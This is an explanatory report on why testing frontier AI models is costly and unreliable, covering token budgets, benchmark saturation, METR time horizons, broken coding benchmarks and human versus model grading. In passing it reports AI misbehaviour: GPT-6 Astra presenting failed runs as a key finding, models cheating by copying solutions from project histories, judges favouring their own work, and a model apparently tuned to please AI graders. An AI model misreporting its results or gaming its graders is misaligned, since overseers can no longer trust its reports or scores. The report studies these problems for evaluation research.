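A single long run also gives the result for every smaller budget, so the researchers could draw a capability curve from one set of runs. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

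McFadyen and colleagues compared the scores at each benchmark's usual budget with those at the much larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
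| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little because evaluators already run them with large budgets. AISI found a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks when it instead measured from 1 million to 10 million tokens. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the token limit. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

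HealthBench is the clearest exception. Every model reached a plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens, and allowing more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. According to AISI, extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. A model giving medical advice has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues also say the plateau may reflect the limits of the model judge rather than those of the models it graded.

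On the capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks, or roughly six, were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. These tasks matter most to someone trying to find out how dangerous a model could be.

The scoring rule is generous in counting a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Someone using the model for real work would have to know which answer to trust. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget raised the score by 15.5 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether it was right, and by 8.3 points when it didn't. A hacker usually does get such feedback, because a break-in either works or fails.

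### Long tasks need large budgets

AISI also found a reason why small budgets hide the hardest tasks in particular. It took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and compared the time each takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

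A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between 5 and 10 times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. These round numbers rise faster than the formula, under which an hour-long task needs only 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The round numbers are best treated as a rough guide, especially because individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

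Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* helps interpret this result. Long tasks cost more when people do them too, since two days of work cost twice as much as one. Some of the extra tokens are needed because the job is bigger. Others go to long searches and repeated attempts at a job that is hard for the model. A small token budget cuts off both, but a model that was good at the task would need only the first kind.

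A token budget that is too small therefore lowers a model's measured time horizon. At the frontier, AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon on its hacking tasks rose sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. If budget had been the only limit, the power law would suggest at least a 20-fold rise from 20 times as many tokens, so other factors probably limited the horizon too.

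The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI had previously estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that the hacking horizon of frontier models was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Applied to the earlier estimate, that would mean doubling about every 2.9 months (4.7 / 1.6), although AISI fitted the two trends to different sets of models. The trend is steeper at the larger budget because newer models make better use of it. McFadyen and colleagues found that they mostly solve harder tasks and succeed more consistently, and only sometimes need fewer tokens. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

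A fixed budget can therefore become less adequate over time. The models in AISI's study are no longer the newest, so the same limits may leave more capability undetected today.

### How large a budget is enough?

HAL's finding that more reasoning often didn't help is compatible with AISI's results, because the two projects varied different things. HAL's higher setting let Claude models use 4,096 tokens for reasoning. AISI let agents work for millions of tokens, so they had time to try things, see them fail and start again.

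There is still good evidence of diminishing returns. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. If each doubling added 3 points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (a little over four doublings) would add about 13 points, and the next 13 would require a budget of a billion tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four agent systems on four benchmarks. All four systems kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain.

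Splitting a token budget among several short attempts is sometimes better than using it all on one long attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts produced at least one correct answer on 61% of questions, compared with 42% for a single attempt with the same total number of tokens. On FrontierMath the difference was only 3 points, and for three of the newest models one long attempt was better. An evaluator who always splits the budget will therefore tend to underestimate new models on tasks that need sustained work.

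A model's score also doesn't always level off as its token budget grows. Evaluators often say they gave a model enough tokens for its score to plateau, but METR (2026) points out that this has no clear meaning if the score never does. AISI, for instance, found gains of up to 59% on its simulated networks when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and saw no plateau. In the later study, two of the five models did level off on The Last Ones. The older one seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newer one was already completing most of the steps.

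Irregular has proposed choosing the budget for each attempt by cost per success, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost every attempt fails, and when it is very large, because much of the money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. In an invented example, ten attempts at $2 each with one success cost $20 per success, ten at $10 with six successes cost about $17, and ten at $50 with seven cost about $71. Choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success makes sense for someone who wants the most successes for the money, but it could be misleading in a safety test, since the seventh success might be an attack that a wealthy attacker would pay for.

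Evaluations become expensive mainly when they need many attempts or very long tasks. At 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The low average presumably reflects discounts for text that the model has read before. At $10 each, five attempts at 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model, so the bill is large for an evaluator that tests many models on several suites with enough repeats. Tasks that take people weeks can cost far more per attempt. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on a single program in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing software from scratch.

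A tight budget can also distort comparisons with people. The blogger joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent on PaperBench, but had four times as long. The extra time may have mattered little, because o1's score had mostly levelled off after the first hour. The same time limit would be much less fair to agents that can keep making progress for days.

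AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives a useful answer for each kind of task. It is also developing ways to forecast high-budget scores from low-budget runs. Until those methods are reliable, an evaluator can only find out how a model would score on a long run by paying for that run.

### Why falling prices don't solve the problem

These problems matter less because running a capable model soon becomes cheap. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. For other levels of performance, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year.

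Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of 5 to 10 times per year when they measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. The two measures differ because newer models often reason at length before answering, so a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to run. The study's data also left out the steep price cuts of 2023.

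These falling prices apply to a fixed level of performance. Evaluators mostly want to test the newest models, which tend to be larger and use more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold per year. Suppose a test costs $10,000 on today's best model. On these trends, getting the same score a year later would cost $1,000 to $2,000, but testing the new best model would cost $30,000 to $180,000. In their data, which run to November 2025, the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose despite cheaper tokens. At the extreme, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

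Tests also use more tokens as models improve, because once models have mastered tasks that take people an hour, evaluators need tasks that take a day. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models still complete tasks at the limit of their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. But unlike a customer who needs one job done, an evaluator has to pay for hundreds, including the failures, and has no use for the finished work.

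It is uncertain whether costs at the frontier will keep rising like this. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent training methods improve models mainly by enabling them to use longer outputs, which would keep running costs high. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that Ord's argument relies on limited data. Both could be right, since an evaluator who always tests the latest model pays the high price every time, and only later users pay less.

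Testing would lose much of its value if testers waited for the price to fall. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk based on Epoch AI's research, Cottier (2025) argues that an ability that is expensive to use today will soon be cheap enough for many people. An expensive test can therefore give governments and companies some warning of abilities that will soon be widely available. Cottier puts the cost of thorough, timely testing at perhaps millions of dollars a year. AISI could afford that, but it would have taken a large part of METR's 2024 budget.

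## Why are harder tests slow and expensive to build?

Even an evaluator that can afford long runs needs tasks that the newest models sometimes fail. When models solve nearly everything in a benchmark, extra runs and larger token budgets can't show how much better they have become. Somebody has to write harder tasks, check that they are fair and, for some kinds of test, pay skilled people to attempt them. By the time the new tasks are ready, models may already be able to solve most of them.

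### How fast tests wear out

MMLU, the general-knowledge test, stayed useful for several years. According to Lee, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, and developers have stopped reporting the results. More recent benchmarks started out much harder but are becoming obsolete faster.

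| Benchmark | What it tests | Early score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many subjects | 13.4% (early 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | very hard mathematics | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) |
| Remote Labor Index | paid freelance projects | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

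FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the tier's last problem still unsolved by AI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have also risen quickly. According to Lee, the top score rose from 13.4% when the test came out in early 2025 to 44.7% in April 2026. Lee thought then that models might begin to saturate the test in a year or two. Seven months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable's score on the Remote Labor Index, reported in the same announcement, still leaves room for improvement. That benchmark, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), counts how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's.

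Well-known benchmarks may attract more effort from developers than others do. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, took a wider sample of 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them from developers' release reports and widely cited papers. For each one they compared the best score with the fifth-best. Their saturation index is

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

where s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of the gap, or roughly how much it would vary by chance. The index is 1 when the top five models tie, and it approaches 0 as they move apart. On this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated (0.7 or more), and 14 of those were very highly saturated (0.9 or more).

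That count depends heavily on how benchmark size is treated. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the results, Akhtar and colleagues treated a benchmark of n questions as if it had only √n. Take an invented benchmark of 400 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%. Its index is 0.84, which is high, if it is treated as having 20 questions, but only 0.03 if it is treated as having all 400. When the researchers used full sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from most to least saturated remained similar. The index also doesn't require high scores, so a benchmark on which the top five models all score 30% would count as saturated too. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate than about how many.

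About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Age and size mattered more consistently when the researchers analysed all the benchmarks' properties together. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula for saturation depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to draw a conclusion.

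### How METR's suite reached its ceiling

Percentage scores on different benchmarks can't be compared with each other. The time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), avoids this problem by expressing AI ability in human working time. On this scale, GPT-2 managed tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 managed tasks that take two to three hours. The scale has no maximum, but measurement is limited by the available tasks, and the hardest ones in the suite METR used in early 2026 took people about 30 hours.

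The curve that METR fits to a model's results has two unknowns, the 50% horizon h and the slope β. Rearranging its formula gives

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the success rate on tasks that take people a time t. If p is one half, the fraction equals 1 and h equals t, whatever the slope. Tasks that a model solves about half the time therefore fix its horizon almost directly.

The slope matters a lot when a model solves most of the longest tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks and the suite contains nothing longer. The fraction is then 4. The horizon is 16 hours if β is 2, 32 hours if β is 1 and 128 hours if β is 0.5. Results on shorter tasks give some idea of the slope, but finding where the model's success rate actually drops to one half requires longer tasks that it often fails.

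METR had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model solved more than 80% of the suite, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by redrawing its tasks and runs at random many times and refitting the curve to each redraw. If a redraw leaves out several of the few tasks that the model failed, the estimated horizon rises sharply. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

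The estimates had also become more sensitive to details of the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The correction probably explains why Becker's starting figure was higher than 12 hours.

All this happened just after METR enlarged the suite in January, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR found that this lowered the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But for Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart about three weeks later, the top was 5.5 times the estimate. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted the warning that measurements above 16 hours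 were unreliable.

New tasks also change what the test measures. With the enlarged suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. As a result, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. An evaluator who keeps adding harder tasks may therefore change the apparent speed of progress as well as the highest level of ability the test can measure.

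METR released another version of its task suite in November 2026, with the report by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Tasks like this leave models more room to improve, but a person has to grade the work.

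### What a longer task costs

Human baselines are expensive because a person has to do the whole task. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would accept such work, since some would have to leave their jobs to do it.

Suppose an evaluator wants two human baselines for each of 50 tasks, and each task takes 32 hours. The baselines would take 3,200 hours of work (50 × 32 × 2), which would cost $160,000 at $50 an hour. Specialists cost more. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for machine-learning engineers in another study, the total would be $480,000. METR counts only successful attempts. If half the attempts failed after a similar amount of work, the evaluator would pay for 6,400 hours, or $960,000. Recruiting people and writing and checking the tasks would bring the total above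 $1 million, about an eighth of what METR spent in 2024.

Two baselines per task would still leave a lot of uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data without treating the human times as exact, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that some people fail can look shorter than it is. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor.

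Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the people METR timed are too small and biased a sample to support its results. METR thinks its times are probably too long compared with ordinary work, because its contractors lack the background knowledge an employee would have. That bias would make the horizons too high, but leaving out failed attempts makes them too low, and nobody knows how far the two cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a more serious possibility because it could change the trend as well as the individual estimates.

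Extra money can't remove all of the delay. A 160-hour attempt takes one person four weeks of full-time work, and somebody must also check the task before the evaluator can use it. Models improve in the meantime. Going from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours to one of 32 hours takes about 1.4 doublings, which is six months at METR's doubling time for models since 2023, or four months at its faster estimate for models since 2024. An evaluator who commissioned the 50 tasks above in February 2026 could therefore have expected the best models to be solving half of them by the summer. Models had already saturated some of the tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing software, before its developers finished building it.

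Tests of hacking ability have a further expense because a clean test needs software flaws that nobody has published. A model may have already read about any public flaw. Unpublished flaws cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a set of 20 costs $1 million to $2 million. Once a flaw becomes public, it is no longer much use for testing later models.

### Flawed and leaked tasks

An evaluator could also make a test harder by demanding more reliability on the tasks it already has. It could measure the length of task a model completes 99% of the time, rather than half the time. METR has decided against this because it would require many more tasks, and because a few broken ones could greatly change the result. If mistakes make 2% of tasks impossible, even a perfect model can't reach 99%.

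Mistakes of this kind are common, even in benchmarks that experts have checked carefully. SWE-bench Verified is a corrected version of an earlier test. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept the 500 that seemed sound. Developers then used this version as a standard measure of coding ability for more than a year.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were responsible. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem, for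 example, required a function called "get_annotation", which the instructions never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the instructions had left out.

Since OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for o3, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

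Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark, using up to 15 turns to test for memorized material. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of the original solutions or problem descriptions. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification number.

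Contamination and bad tests make each other worse. When a test requires an arbitrary name, a model that remembers the solution can pass, but one that has never seen it can't guess the name. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory of the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

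OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks. In a separate review, AI agents supervised by humans judged 27.4% to be broken, and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

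The best score, 80.3%, is higher than the 70% that would be possible if every broken task were unsolvable. Some of the tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories. Because these errors can raise or lower a score, nobody can correct it just by subtracting the broken tasks.

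Both benchmarks took their tasks from the records of real software projects, which saves the expense of writing them. But the projects' programmers wrote each test to check one particular change, often after long discussions that the model never sees. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing AI. This would cost more, though AI can reduce the cost of checking the tasks. In the second audit, the AI agents' classifications of flaws overlapped with the engineers' in 74% of cases.

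### Testing without a fixed benchmark

Another option is to give models problems that nobody has solved. FrontierMath has a set of these, and a project called First Proof collects others. Models can't have memorised the answers, and an evaluator can give the same new problems to several models at once for a fair comparison. But each problem can be used only once, because later models may have been trained on the solution. Solving one can show that a model has reached a certain level. However, safety testers often need to know that a model hasn't reached that level, and failure is weak evidence of this because the problem may be too hard for anyone.

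METR has tried a test with no fixed maximum. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. METR measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and allowed six models up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise.

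For this comparison, METR needed to know how much human work each improvement had taken. It interviewed two of the contest's most active participants and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. If AI estimates of difficulty proved reliable, evaluators could avoid much of the cost of human baselines. However, a single match with two people's recollections is weak evidence, and METR calls the figure very uncertain. AI estimates are also hardest to check on tasks that take weeks, where they would save evaluators the most money.

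Productivity studies compare people's work with and without AI, which measures something closer to what employers care about. METR found no significant gain in a preliminary study in 2025, but by early 2026 its method had become less reliable, and METR was considering surveys and observational data instead. Such studies can also take months, and a newer model may replace the one being tested before they finish.

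Developers can observe how their own staff use AI, which costs much less than running an experiment. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of such tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. If METR's curve passes through the midpoints of these ranges, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours on METR's suite in February.

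Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees such differences as evidence that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. Agents do seem to be much less capable at real work than benchmarks suggest. Real work is messier than METR's self-contained tasks with clear goals, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The evidence on how fast agents are improving is less clear. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict. At 50% success, by the rough calculation above, the horizon doubled about every five months from March to October, only slightly slower than METR's 131 days.

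In observational data, an agent's success rate could stay flat while the agent improves, because staff choose which jobs to give it and may choose harder ones as it gets better. Two companies' figures aren't comparable unless their staff do similar work and count success in the same way, and outsiders see only what each company decides to publish. The data also arrives after people have started using a model, too late to help decide whether to release it to them.

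When existing tests can no longer measure a model's ability, its developer may have to rely on opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out a dangerous level of research ability in earlier models. Anthropic then asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. They said no, and Anthropic relied on their answers when it decided that the model had not reached the dangerous level.

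## When is human judgement needed to grade AI work?

A program can grade an answer only if someone can specify in advance what a good answer looks like, in a form the program can check. This specification is a single letter for a multiple-choice question and a suite of tests for a bug fix.

Good work is much harder to specify for reports, designs and research results. Two good reports on the same subject may share almost no sentences, and a program that checks for a thousand words and a chart would pass bad reports as easily as good ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A simple automatic check would probably have accepted the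 write-up because it had results and a conclusion. Spotting the mistake required a reader who knew how such experiments go wrong.

### Code that passes its tests

Even in software, tests cover only part of what makes work usable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed those programmers' tests, which it never saw, 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none good enough to merge into the projects' official code.

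Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none of the four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor or missing documentation, and in one the main function was wrong. METR guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. Both projects have stricter standards than most software, so the same code might have been acceptable elsewhere.

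In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. Maintainers decide which patches their projects accept. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

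To check how consistent the maintainers were, METR also mixed in 47 patches that human programmers had written and the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw score of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half the patches that passed the tests.

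With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for good work could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. That would mean a gap of roughly 17 to 30 points, which is large even at the low end. This range is wider than METR's margin of error, which doesn't account for uncertainty in the acceptance rate.

The maintainers also found that GPT-5's code was substantially worse than Claude Opus 4's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's in style and in following the projects' conventions. The tests did not show this difference, since each model passed them on 60 to 63 of the 95 issues.

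Automatic tests may also exaggerate the speed of progress, but this is much less clear. Maintainers' scores rose by 9.6 points a year less than test scores, but the difference could be due to chance, and it shrank to 4 points when METR counted only models that were the best of their time.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

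Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found a good solution wrongly marked as a failure on only one issue. In this sample, the tests were far more often too lenient than too strict. The balance may be different for newer models, because once a model has solved nearly all the fair problems, most of its remaining failures could be on the unfair ones.

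### Grading by hand

Epoch AI has built evaluations based on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The idea began with Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from Epoch's work, and the agents failed all three. In the newer version, graders use a rubric listing what an employee's work would have to get right. The score is the share of items the AI's work satisfies.

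In November, Hong (2026) reported results for six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

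A model that scores 65% can't necessarily do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues noted in October that models may be earning their points on the easier rubric items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Epoch would have rejected or returned every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so one or two unusual tasks could move an average by several points. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. A finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore does not cover work that Epoch has already partly handed over to AI.

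*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI agents' work with finished professional work. Each of its 240 projects includes a real client's brief and files, along with the work that a paid professional delivered. The agent gets the brief and the files. Human graders then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

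*AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that the panel for the first results had 40 judges. Scale AI, which runs the grading, sorted through hundreds of failed submissions from that round. A program could have caught many of the 35.7% that were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or empty folders. But another 45.6% were below a professional standard, and it is hard to see how a program could have caught that.

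Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a later submission for a client who wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but a grader had to open the 3D file to discover that the picture came from an image generator and that the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

This kind of checking takes time. As an invented example, suppose a grader needs half an hour per project and costs $50 an hour. Grading all 240 projects would cost $6,000 per model with one grader per project, or $18,000 with three. By comparison, the agents' usual budget of $50 per project comes to at most $12,000. The Center for AI Safety says the benchmark gets more expensive to score as models improve, presumably because a nearly good design takes longer to check than an empty folder, which anyone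 can reject at a glance.

### Model judges

The obvious way to save this money is to have a model do the grading. An evaluator gives this model, called the judge, the task, the answer and usually a rubric or a model solution, and the judge returns a mark. Sometimes the judge gets two answers and picks the better one. RAND compared five methods of grading with a rubric on four benchmarks that experts had already graded. The methods included giving the judge the whole rubric at once and breaking it into separate criteria.

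Grading with an AI judge can be much cheaper than grading with an expert. PaperBench has about 416 requirements per paper. If an expert needed two minutes for each and cost $150 an hour, grading one attempt at one paper would take about 14 hours and cost about $2,080. OpenAI's cheaper judge did it for $66 and its more expensive one for about $830. An AI judge can also grade overnight and apply the same instructions to every answer.

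But RAND says existing judges are biased and fragile, and often disagree with experts in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. The Remote Labor Index shows what can go wrong. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened both pieces of work in the proper applications and inspected them as a client would. It tuned the judge on four earlier models until the judge accepted about as much of their work as human graders had (3.3%), then tried it on two newer models.

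| Model | Accepted by human graders | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 (6.25%) | 43 of 240 (17.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 (8.33%) | 45 of 240 (18.8%) |

Even if the judge had accepted all 15 of GPT-5.5's good projects, it would have been wrong about the other 28. It still put both new models well above the older ones, and its ranking of the models correlated closely with the human ranking (0.90). The Center for AI Safety therefore considers such a judge useful for tracking relative progress, but not a substitute for people when measuring what a model can do.

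Its explanation is that grading a design takes many of the skills needed to make one. A judge that can't reliably operate 3D software won't notice that a picture is fake. The benchmark's setup may add to the problem, because a second agent criticises the work and the first revises it before submission. A judge that overlooks the same kinds of flaws as the critic would then have fewer left that it could detect.

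An error that grows with each new model is a particular problem when testing frontier models, because evaluators can only tune a judge on work that people have already graded, which is always the work of older models.

AI judges may also favour their own work. In Epoch's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. If a judge does the same when comparing models, its maker gains an advantage in the results. Using a judge from a third company would avoid the most direct form of this bias, but not a general preference for writing that sounds like AI.

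A model may also learn what judges like. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, but the worry is reasonable because a model rewarded in training for pleasing a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

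Britain's AISI has proposed a statistical framework for measuring such faults. Evaluators collect marks from both people and model judges and fit a regression that separates the quality of the work from the habits of the grader. A simplified version is

mark = q + g + b

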